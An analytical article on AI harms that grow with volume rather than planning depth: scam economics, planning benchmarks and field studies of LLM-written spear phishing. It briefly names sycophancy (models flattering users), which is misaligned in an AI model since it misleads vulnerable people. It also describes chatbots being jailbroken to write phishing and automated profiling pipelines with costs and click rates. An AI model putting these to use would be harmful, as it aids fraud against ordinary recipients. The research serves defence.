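# AI harms that grow with volume rather than planning: fraud, harmful advice, fabricated content and mass influence

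## What counts as a short-horizon harm

Some harms from artificial intelligence come from a single output, such as a false email that its reader believes, bad medical advice, or an invented court case that a lawyer copies into a filing. The damage grows with the number of such outputs. Other harms would need an AI system to carry out a long plan, for instance to break into a company's network unaided. How well AI systems plan matters a great deal for the break-in but may hardly matter for the email.

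Suppose a fraudster emails a link to a fake bank page to a hundred thousand addresses. If one recipient in a thousand believes it, the fraud works a hundred times, and the failed emails cost almost nothing. A twenty-step network attack, in which the attacker has to find a way in, get a password, use it to reach a second machine, and so on, fails if any one step goes wrong. A system that writes plausible text but plans badly would therefore be very useful for the email fraud and nearly useless for the network attack.

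### Planning depth

The planning depth of a harm is the number of dependent steps the AI system itself must choose and get right before the harm occurs. A short-horizon harm has a planning depth of one or a few steps. Long-task ability is an AI system's ability to finish a task of many dependent steps without human help.

Steps count toward depth only if they depend on one another and the AI system chooses them. A program that emails twenty strangers has a depth of one, because a badly written third email does not affect the fourth. If the fraudster buys the address list, builds the fake page and moves the money, those steps do not count, even though some are hard, because the fraudster planned them.

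Planning depth is different from how long the contact lasts. A romance scam can run for months, but if a person decides when to bring up the sick relative and the hospital bill, and a language model only writes each evening's message, the planning depth is one because each message only has to fit the conversation so far. The depth rises if the model has to judge when to ask for money, because asking too early can end the scam. An AI agent (a model that can use software tools and act by itself), by contrast, might get through a network in an hour but need dozens of correct choices to do it.

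The number of turns in a conversation is also a poor guide to a harm's horizon. When someone discusses a delusion with a chatbot over three hundred turns, the chatbot may just agree with each message, which requires no planning for later replies. An agent, however, can work for a day on a single instruction.

Planning depth is sometimes hard to count. The writer Cal Newport, in *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, points out that people in a serious conversation simulate how different replies might shift the mood. A persuasive model may need to do something similar within a single reply. Planning depth doesn't include this, because it is the number of actions that must go right in sequence, not the amount of thinking behind each one. This makes no difference for a bulk email, but people could reasonably disagree about whether a months-long scam that an AI system runs alone has a depth of three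 or thirty.

An attempt is one message, call or answer that could cause harm, and volume is the number of attempts in a given period. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. It is only meaningful if the result is specified, because different results give different rates. Of a thousand people who receive a fraudulent email, thirty might click the link, two might type in a password and none might lose money.

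### Four families of harm

Fraud and impersonation are the most familiar type of short-horizon harm. Criminals choose the target and supply a bank account to receive the money, and they use a language model to write the message or a cloned voice to make the call.

A chatbot gives harmful advice when its answer to someone who is ill, in distress or otherwise vulnerable is wrong or dangerous. One cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice.

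Fabricated content, often called hallucination, is false material that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. It does damage through overreliance, which means acting on a system's output without checking it as carefully as its error rate requires.

In mass influence messaging, somebody uses models to write political or other persuasive material in bulk, hoping to change opinions or votes.

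Fraud and mass influence involve an attacker who wants the result and can pick targets, discard failures and rewrite messages that a filter has caught. Harmful advice and fabricated content mostly arise in ordinary use, where a user asks a normal question and nobody wants the resulting harm. In ordinary use, the volume is the number of questions people ask.

### Approximate retrieval and the Blocks World tests

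The amount of planning a harm requires matters for more than classification, because language models planned very badly in 2023 and some people found that reassuring.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, argued in an influential 2023 column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that language models do approximate retrieval: they produce answers by recombining remembered patterns, not by reasoning from principles. Unlike a database, which returns the exact record stored in it, a language model rebuilds an answer word by word from probabilities, mixing material as it goes. It cannot guarantee even a faithful copy of a text it has memorised, and nothing in the process establishes that its answer is right. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024), a revised version of the column, attributes both the models' apparent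 creativity and their hallucinations to this mixing.

Recalling a memorized answer can look like reasoning. Kambhampati compares this to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested analytical skill the first time anyone asked it, but now it mostly tests whether the candidate has rehearsed. So his group looked for planning problems where memory would not help.

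In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on Blocks World, a standard puzzle in planning research. Coloured blocks sit on a table or on each other, and the task is to build a particular stack. The solver may pick up a block only if nothing lies on top of it, and may put it down only on the table or on a block with a clear top. An early move can therefore make a later one impossible, so the steps depend on each other in the way that planning depth requires. The researchers gave GPT-4 600 problems with three to five blocks each, stated the rules in the prompt, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems (210 without a worked example and 206 with one), and human volunteers did far better. Kambhampati's column puts GPT-4's success rate at 30%.

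The group then disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and objects, without changing the rules or logic. One version used misleading words and another used random ones. With misleading words and no worked example, GPT-4 solved 1 problem in 600. Its best result on any disguised version was 54, or 9%, after the group showed it an example with every move explained. Renaming makes no difference to conventional planning programs. A person would probably find the disguised puzzle harder too, but a drop from 210 solved problems to 1 is hard to explain if GPT-4 was working from the stated rules.

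Kambhampati (2023) based a joke on these results. In April 2023, when talk of GPT-4 as a first spark of general intelligence was common, he told anyone afraid of a murderous GPT-4 to give it a simple planning problem. "Worry not," he wrote. "Planning has got your back." The column repeats the joke and labels it tongue-in-cheek.

### From weak planning to little harm

Taken literally, the joke turns into an argument. Serious damage takes planning, language models cannot plan, and so language models cannot do serious damage.

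People have published versions of this argument, but usually about human extinction rather than harm in general. Yann LeCun, then a senior researcher at Meta, called the existential threat "complete B.S." in a 2024 interview and said that language models lack reasoning and planning, according to Digital Watch's *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from experiments that attributed the models' abilities to memory, fluency, and following instructions and examples. Even that press release describes fraud and fake news as real problems. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi (2025), one of the researchers, called fake news and propaganda the most pressing misuse, because a bad actor can now produce them in perfect English at almost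 no cost. So the people who make the argument most carefully already exempt short-horizon harms from it, and a reader who extends it to all harms is mistaken.

Kambhampati does not draw that inference, and his comments on danger point the other way. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) warn against the rush to build agents from language models because "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". Before the 2020 US election, he had written about voice-cloning fraud and faked videos of candidates in an opinion piece for The Hill, *Perception won't be reality, once AI can manipulate what we see*. It opens with thieves who took a quarter of a million dollars from an energy company by using AI to imitate the voice of the chief executive's boss, and who did the rest of the work themselves.

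His theory also gives a reason to expect harm from models that plan badly. Kambhampati and colleagues note that language models look competent at planning when the parts of a task barely interact, or when a person keeps correcting the model. They liken the second case to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was reading its questioner's cues. Bulk fraud fits both descriptions, because each email stands alone and a criminal handles whatever needs coordinating. The column also includes a small case of harm from fabricated content. Travellers bought guidebooks generated largely by language models, which only had to look usable when sold, and found that the plans in them did not work.

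### What newer models do on the same tests

The Blocks World results are now out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to write out long chains of intermediate text before answering, and Kambhampati's group tested it within a week. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones, but only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least twenty steps. The paper describes o1-preview as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers.

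In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. They generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains from an international planning competition. They gave the models no tools and used a program to validate every plan. For comparison, they ran conventional planners with half an hour per task.

| Solver | Test | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
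|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocks World problems | 210 | 1 |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocks World problems | 587 | 317 |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 competition tasks | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 360 competition tasks | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 competition tasks | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 360 competition tasks | 234 | 234 |

Several of the valid plans were more than 200 steps long. Memory may still have helped, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the disguise. But on the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the puzzles were disguised, so recall cannot fully explain its results.

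Not every recent model does this well when asked for a plan directly. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) returned to disguised Blocks World, where Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 33%. GPT-5.4 reached 100% when it instead translated the problem into formal language for a conventional planner and other model-driven components fixed errors along the way. Another language model graded these tests, which is a weaker check than a validation program but could hardly explain a gap of that size. The planner result supports Newport's caution from the days of GPT-4. He thought language models would never truly plan, but when he asked whether that made us safe, he answered "Not necessarily", because developers could combine them with programs that do.

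In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati keeps his theory, placing the newer models between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, and accepts that they can work. He may be right about the mechanism, but it is secondary for anyone worried about harm, because a correct twenty-step plan does the same damage whether the model reasoned its way to it or retrieved it.

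Outside puzzles, agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the figure at about a working week for the strongest recent models. Poor planning therefore no longer offers much protection against the twenty-step operation. Whether it ever protected anyone from the four families of harm is a separate question, which depends on what the AI system contributes in each case and what people do for it.

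## Why many cheap attempts can replace a long plan

Simple arithmetic shows why unreliability ruins a twenty-step network attack but hardly hurts a bulk email fraud.

### Chains and separate attempts

If a plan has n steps that each work with probability p, and any failure ruins it, the plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. N separate attempts, each with a success rate of q, produce N × q successes on average. So 10,000 emails that each have a 0.1% chance of producing a payment should bring in about ten payments, and the chance of getting none is roughly 1 in 22,000.

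If accuracy per step drops from 95% to 90%, a twenty-step plan's chance of success falls from 36% to 12%. A fraudster who sends the same email to many people would still get nine payments instead of ten if the email's success rate dropped by a tenth.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, makes the same distinction when it rates tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Debugging a complex system is a long task in METR's sense, because each fix reveals problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

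More worryingly, the formula for chains also means that small gains in accuracy per step let a system complete much longer chains, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A system has an even chance of finishing about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 690 at 99.9%. The 95% is an illustration, not an estimate of what today's systems achieve. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running total, which takes no planning. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written-out reasoning, could not manage four steps, while GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. Models have improved since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that their capabilities are getting harder to measure.

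Real agents probably don't have a constant p either. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without written reasoning made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a steady rate. He withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because a new analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Zhao then showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the data behind that analysis can't establish whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a steady failure rate, would produce the same curve, because the agents still going after an hour are mostly the ones with easy tasks. So pⁿ is a simplification, and it is unclear whether it is too high or too low.

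An attack that needs many steps can still succeed if it is tried often enough. If each of twenty steps has a 50% chance of working, the whole chain succeeds about once in a million tries, so someone who could run it a million times for free should expect one success. In practice, a failed break-in costs money and may alert the defender, so attackers cannot count on a million tries.

### When volume stops working

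Making many attempts works for an attacker when four conditions hold: a failure does the attacker little harm, one attempt doesn't make the others less likely to succeed, targets don't run out, and each success is useful on its own. It's fairly easy to see why each condition matters by imagining the 10,000 emails without it.

If a scam email succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 emails have an expected yield of ten victims. If each attempt takes $10 of somebody's time, those ten successes cost $100,000, and the fraud loses money unless the average victim pays more than $10,000. If a spam filter blocks the message after 500 copies, the expected number of successes drops from ten to one half. If only 2,000 people have the kind of job the scam exploits, the fraudster can expect two victims. Emailing each of them five times will not produce ten, because somebody who saw through the first email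 will probably see through the fifth.

The last condition matters less for theft than for politics. Each stolen payment adds to a thief's total, but a campaign that needs to change 500 votes to swing a local election gains nothing if it changes only ten.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together, which matters when one AI model answers everyone. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question about a medicine, and the chance of a dangerous answer is 0.1%. If the errors are independent, about ten people will get a dangerous answer. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody gets a dangerous one and a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 do. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the worst outcome is far more likely in the second.

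Real models fall somewhere in between. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. Medical questions may differ from software tasks, but if they are at all similar, asking the same model again is a weak check on its first answer. Consistent errors do have one advantage, which is that a developer who corrects one corrects it for everyone.

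### Herley's model of the attacker's problem

Failed fraud attempts usually cost the scammer something, so making many attempts is profitable only if the failures cost less in total than the successes bring in. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley worked out this limit in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). He treated it as a false-alarm problem, in which scammers must decide whom to spend effort on and many of the people they pick will yield nothing.

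| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of people in the population |
| d | Victim density: the share of them from whom an attacker would gain |
| G | Net gain from attacking one of these potential victims |
| C | Cost of attacking anyone else |
| tp | True positive rate: the share of potential victims whom the attacker goes after |
| fp | False positive rate: the share of everyone else whom the attacker goes after |

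The attacker's expected return is

(d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N

The part before the minus sign is the income from potential victims, and the part after it is the effort wasted on everyone else. An attacker who goes after the whole population has tp = 1 and fp = 1. The return is then positive only if

d > C / (G + C)

Whether attacking everyone is profitable depends heavily on C, the cost of a failed attempt. Suppose a successful scam brings in $500 and a failed one costs $10, mostly in labour. Attacking everyone is then profitable only if more than 1 person in 51 is a potential victim. If a failure costs $0.10 instead, the threshold falls to 1 in 5,001. In a population of a million people with 1,000 potential victims, the same scam would lose about $9.5 million at the higher cost and make about $400,000 at the lower one.

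When attacking everyone doesn't pay, the attacker has to select targets. Herley gives an example in which a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker, shown one potential victim and one other person, can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy is to attack 81.8% of the potential victims and 18.2% of everyone else. If only one in a hundred is, the most profitable strategy reaches 34% of the potential victims, because the rest are too hard to distinguish from people who wouldn't fall for the scam. A tenfold fall in the density of potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

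Bad luck is also a problem for attackers with a limited budget. Suppose a success is worth 1,000 failures, and the attacker picks targets as well as possible. Herley calculates a 36.8% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000 attacks. If each attack costs $20, an attacker this unlucky has lost $20,000 and cannot tell whether to carry on. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has a 60.1% chance of running out of money before the first success.

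### Spam and the near-zero cost of failure

Herley mentions spam as a case where C is close to zero. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured spam's success rate in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They altered some of the outgoing messages so that the links led to harmless copies of the advertised websites, and counted how many people clicked and how many went on to buy.

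One spam campaign for an online pharmacy sent about 350 million emails over 26 days and produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12 million emails. The researchers counted a sale when somebody reached the purchase page, since the copied site took no money. The orders would have come to $2,731.88. Scaling up from the roughly 1.5% of the network they saw, the researchers estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying their rates to other kinds of spam.

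Even here the cost of sending mattered. Commercial spammers charged a little under $80 per million emails, and only one email in 12 million led to a sale. At that price, this campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send, roughly nine times its revenue. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price.

The campaign also only partly met two of the other conditions. A widely used blacklist included 81% of the hijacked machines that reported back, and those not already listed but added later were typically added within an hour and a half. Nearly 40% of the addresses on the mailing lists were repeats. Storm kept going because it could recruit new machines, partly by emailing people links to its own malware.

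All of this happened before language models could write a decent email. Storm filled in templates, with a planning depth of one, and relied on volume. Spammers never needed AI to send messages cheaply, so a language model saves them very little if it only writes the opening message, and more after somebody replies.

### What changes when software answers the replies

In the scam Herley analyzes, a stranger offers a share of a stolen fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Sending the first email costs almost nothing. But each reply starts a correspondence that may take days of work, all of it wasted if the target becomes suspicious just before paying. Herley treats the attack as beginning when the scammer answers a reply.

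This could explain why the emails are so absurd. On one website that collects them, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries, although by then many people associated Nigeria with this scam. Herley argues that a more believable story would bring in more replies, some from people who would eventually pay, but the cost of corresponding with everyone else would cancel out the gain. A ridiculous story makes sceptics delete the email, so the people who answer are unusually likely to pay. He infers this from the economics rather than from scammers' accounts, so it may overstate how deliberate the wording was. The argument still works if scammers simply kept using whatever made money.

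The explanation depends on replies being expensive to handle, but language models can now handle them cheaply. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten language models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which patio furniture is free but the buyer must pay for delivery in advance. The same model played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The delivery fee was $70, or $35 if the buyer insisted on paying half up front.

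The share of buyers who paid is weak evidence about real people, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The cost, about 1.5 cents per conversation, is more informative. At that price, Herley's condition holds if one respondent in about 2,300 sends $35. Real scammers have expenses that Squire left out, including an account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money. They also need a model that complies, and one of the ten, Grok, refused every time. But a thousand failed conversations would cost about $15 in computing, whereas Herley's unlucky attacker lost $20,000.

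With replies this cheap, a scammer has much less reason to deter sceptics. The model predicts that scammers will send more believable opening messages to people they used to ignore, and that more of their conversations will fail. The next section covers measurements of how often people click on such messages.

Defenders can make failed attempts a burden for scammers again. Herley suggested deliberately adding false positives, people who look like promising victims but never pay. Hobbyists known as scambaiters already did this by hand. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to play the victim. Over five months, it exchanged 18,797 messages with human scammers in 2,638 conversations. Wasting time does little against scam software, which costs almost nothing to run. But these systems also try to get the scammer to reveal the bank account where the money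 should go.

Bank accounts that scammers can use to receive stolen money are scarce. They often belong to "mules", people whom criminals recruit to receive and pass on the money, and a bank can close an account once somebody reports it. In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) simulated a scammer who starts with 50 mule accounts and talks to a mixture of real victims and bots posing as victims. In their baseline setting, the scammer began to lose money once bots made up 55% to 60% of contacts. The researchers present this very high share as a property of their model, not a forecast.

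In the same study, when the scammer contacted people eight times as fast, the 50 accounts ran out in 0.08 days instead of 0.68, after almost the same number of conversations. Cutting the cost of each message to an eighth raised the average return per conversation from 29.3 to 40.1 points, but the scammer then stayed longer with the bots, gave away accounts sooner and had 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying the average return by the number of conversations gives nearly the same total as before. So cheaper labour did not help much while the number of accounts was the main limit.

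With an eighth as many defensive bots per contact, the scammer held almost four times as many conversations and earned nearly twice as much from each. This defence therefore has to grow with the scammer's contact list, and it is not obvious who would pay for that.

### Breadth and depth together

Before language models, attackers generally had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) calls these breadth and depth. A spammer chooses breadth, and a group that spends months getting into one bank chooses depth. Ordinary people have been fairly safe from skilled, personal attacks because the human effort would cost more than an attacker could make from them.

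The paper sets this out in a toy economic model, in which an exploit is a way of taking advantage of a flaw in software:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The development cost explains why criminals concentrate on popular software. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so the smaller program usually isn't worth attacking. Herley had found that variety protects people in a similar way. In one of his examples, an attacker reaches 34% of potential victims when they all share one weakness, but only about 2% when they are split among twenty weaknesses that each need a separate attack.

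A language model can weaken this protection if it does the tailoring cheaply. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95%, while a conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 with a precision just under 70%. The model also found private matters that no such tool looks for, including an executive's affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models and $1.50 with the tool. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the extra cost would pay off if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents. The experiment assumes the criminal already has the emails, so it shows only what a model adds after a break-in.

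Unreliable model output is much less of an obstacle to high-volume attacks than it would be in a hospital. Carlini and colleagues argue that if 1% or 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attack loses 1% or 10% of its potential value. By contrast, a plan with 100 dependent steps, each with a 1% failure rate, would have only a 37% chance of success.

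This argument holds for income, but profit can fall faster. An attacker who spends $90 to earn $100 loses the entire profit if a tenth of the attempts fail, because the $90 is already spent. The argument also assumes that a failed attempt does the attacker little further harm. That is true of a blackmail email about an affair that never happened, but a clumsy attempt to break into a server may lead its owner to fix the flaw and warn others. In both cases, the damage to the attacker depends on the loss from each failure as well as the error rate, as in Herley's model.

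### A formula for ordinary use

Herley's model needs an attacker who chooses targets and stops when the money runs out. Most harmful advice and fabricated content has no such person behind it. A different product describes these harms:

expected harm = conversations × rate of harmful replies × share acted on × average severity

Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 million conversations each contain one reply. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, there are 10,000 harmful replies, and if people act on one in a hundred of those, 100 people are harmed. The severity for each person can range from a wasted afternoon to death.

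This formula has no term corresponding to C, because people have these conversations for their own reasons and the harm doesn't need to be profitable to occur. A low enough victim density can make a fraud attack pointless, but in ordinary use a mistake that affects one user in a million will still happen to somebody if enough people ask.

The factors are hard to measure separately, because the people most likely to get a harmful reply may also be the most likely to act on it. Suppose that 1% of the 100 million conversations involve somebody in a crisis, and that in those conversations harmful replies are ten times as common and ten times as likely to be acted on. Then 100 people come to harm through the crisis conversations and 99 through all the others, for a total of 199. Averaging each rate over all conversations and multiplying the averages would give only about 119. An estimate therefore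 has to use the share acted on among people who received harmful replies, and tests on typical users can badly understate the danger.

Because these factors multiply, making a model safer does not always reduce harm. If a developer halves the rate of harmful replies while the number of conversations doubles, and the other factors stay the same, as many people are harmed as before.

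## Phishing messages written by language models

Phishing messages are made to look harmless so that people will open a link, type in a password or send money. Most use the same text for everyone, but spear phishing uses details about the recipient. Researchers have tested in real inboxes whether language models can produce spear phishing in bulk. Carlini and colleagues warned about this combination of wide reach and personal detail.

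### A sequence designed by people

In automated spear phishing, software gathers public information about a person, a language model condenses it into a profile, and a model uses the profile to write an email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used this sequence on several thousand university staff in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*.

The researchers did nearly all the planning. They decided what to look up, wrote the instructions for each stage, invented a set of possible senders and picked a model for each job by comparing samples. The models followed the instructions, although they also chose a sender from the list and a topic for the email. Later stages depend on earlier ones, so a profile of the wrong person leads to an email that is irrelevant to the recipient. The planning is therefore a few steps deep, and a mistake in any step spoils one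 email out of thousands.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave the model more freedom, though people still wrote the detailed instructions for the emails. Their agent searched the web and decided when it had enough material, usually after two to five sources. It wrote an accurate and useful profile for 88% of the participants and profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases.

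### The Braunschweig field study

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They targeted 7,741 employees and found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of them. Of these, 3,310 got an automatically personalised email. Another 100, picked at random, got one personalised by hand by a senior researcher with phishing expertise. The researcher spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each email.

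Everyone else got a generic email, either a password-reset message modelled on the university's earlier exercises or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. For the personalised emails, the researchers used small open models on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a criminal might avoid online services that keep records. They read all the emails before sending any and removed four.

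People clicked on 3.9% of the generic emails, 10.0% of the automatically personalised ones and 24.2% of the hand-personalised ones. Among the generic emails, the click rate was 4.1% for those written by humans and 3.7% for those written by GPT-4o, so fluent writing alone did not help the attacker here.

The paper's estimate that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate is probably too high. The 10.0% is a share of emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered, and it would be 10.4% if calculated the same way. More importantly, people without public information received only generic emails, and they clicked on those less often than their colleagues did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

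| Public information about the recipient | Clicks on generic emails | Clicks on automatically personalised emails |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | none sent |
| Least | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
| Medium | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Most | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |
| All with public information | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |

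Among comparable people, personalised emails had a click rate of 10.4%, about 1.8 times the 5.9% for generic ones. Some of that difference may still come from the subject matter, since the personalised emails were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, and the generic ones were about passwords and a survey.

Oddly, personalisation hardly worked on the people with the most public information. Greater caution doesn't seem to explain this, because they were no less likely than others to click on the generic emails, although fewer than 200 of them received one. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and included fewer concrete details in the emails. This may be a weakness of small models, since ChatGPT wrote better profiles in an informal trial.

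In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four increasing amounts of information about their jobs. With each added level, the odds that a participant would say they'd open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague would not normally have raised the matter by email. They knew that the emails were simulated, so their answers are better evidence about what makes an email convincing than about how often people click.

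### The price of an extra click

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at 3 cents per email. They generated 4,010 emails for about $120, with $20 spent on web searches and $100 on about 50 hours of graphics card rental. Elsewhere they give a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people who got an automatically personalised email, or 4.5 cents each. The smaller number of recipients explains only part of the difference, because $120 divided by 3,310 is 3.6 cents. The other $30 might cover sending the emails, which the $120 doesn't include, but they don't itemise the $150.

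At the reported click rates, personalising 100 emails costs $3 and brings in 6.1 more clicks, or about 49 cents per additional click. The cost per click is higher against the fairer baseline. If the 3,177 delivered emails had been generic, they would have drawn about 186 clicks instead of 330. The 144 additional clicks cost 69 cents each at $0.03 per email, or $1.04 each if the whole campaign cost $150.

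Writing phishing emails by hand is not always much more expensive. Each email takes seven minutes, which costs about $4 at the average American wage, or $22 for each click beyond what a generic email would get. At the worldwide average wage, which Heiding and colleagues put at $2.25 an hour, each extra click costs $1.43, though few people earning that wage could match a senior phishing researcher. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost, because writing to all 3,310 people by hand would take 386 hours.

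### Why other experiments found 54% or 11%

Heiding and colleagues got far higher click rates. They divided 101 volunteers at random into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a reworked spam email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that people could correct before sending. The automated emails came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than those used in Braunschweig, but this is only one of several reasons to expect a higher rate.

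The volunteers had signed up through university flyers and mailing lists for a $5 gift card, and they expected "targeted marketing emails". They had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easy to find online. Many were students, and the emails offered them research opportunities. In Braunschweig, by contrast, the university had warned its staff about the exercise a week before it began and told them to delete anything suspicious. Those emails also came from outside senders the staff had no reason to expect.

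Each group had only about 25 people. The true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 71%, so the finding that AI matched human experts is imprecise. Some people may never have seen their email. The 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reports that only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their gift card within a week.

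The human experts also had a different task from the researcher in Braunschweig. They wrote one email about interdisciplinary research jobs and sent it to their whole group. It did as well as emails based on the AI tool's research into each recipient, so for a narrow audience a well-chosen offer may work as well as personal details. The comparison is not very reliable, because a formatting error turned much of the experts' email into one long link for 11 of the 24 recipients. Eight of those 11 clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

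The Reuters test involved 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen phishing emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work, according to the account reprinted by Carrier Management. About 11% of the volunteers clicked, but most received more than one email, so the success rate per email was lower. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5%.

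This is close to the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig, and these emails were also generic apart from the recipient's name. It is below the 5.8% that the security company Proofpoint found across millions of test emails to its clients' employees. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. The test shows that chatbots can write phishing emails that some older people will click on. It can't show that older people are easier to fool. It also can't show that AI made the emails more effective, because it had no human-written emails for comparison.

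The Braunschweig study is the best guide to what personalisation adds, since it compared randomly chosen staff at work. Its absolute rates may not carry over to real attacks. The warning probably lowered them, but the researchers also had an advantage that criminals lack, because they had put their server on the spam filter's list of trusted senders.

### From clicks to losses

All of these experiments end when the recipient clicks the link, but the victim normally has to enter a password or card number before the criminal can take anything.

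*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that an American research university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.47% of the emails. In the campaigns that also asked for login details, they submitted those details in response to 2.99% of emails. The two rates cover different sets of campaigns, but they suggest that most people who click do not submit their login details.

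The 2020 study *Sunrise to Sunset* followed 4.8 million visitors to real phishing pages over a year. At least 7.42% of them gave away their login details and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. If the same share applied in Braunschweig, the 144 additional clicks would have led to about 11 more victims. The share might be lower there, because people who follow a link about a conference may be less ready to enter a password than people who think their bank has written to them.

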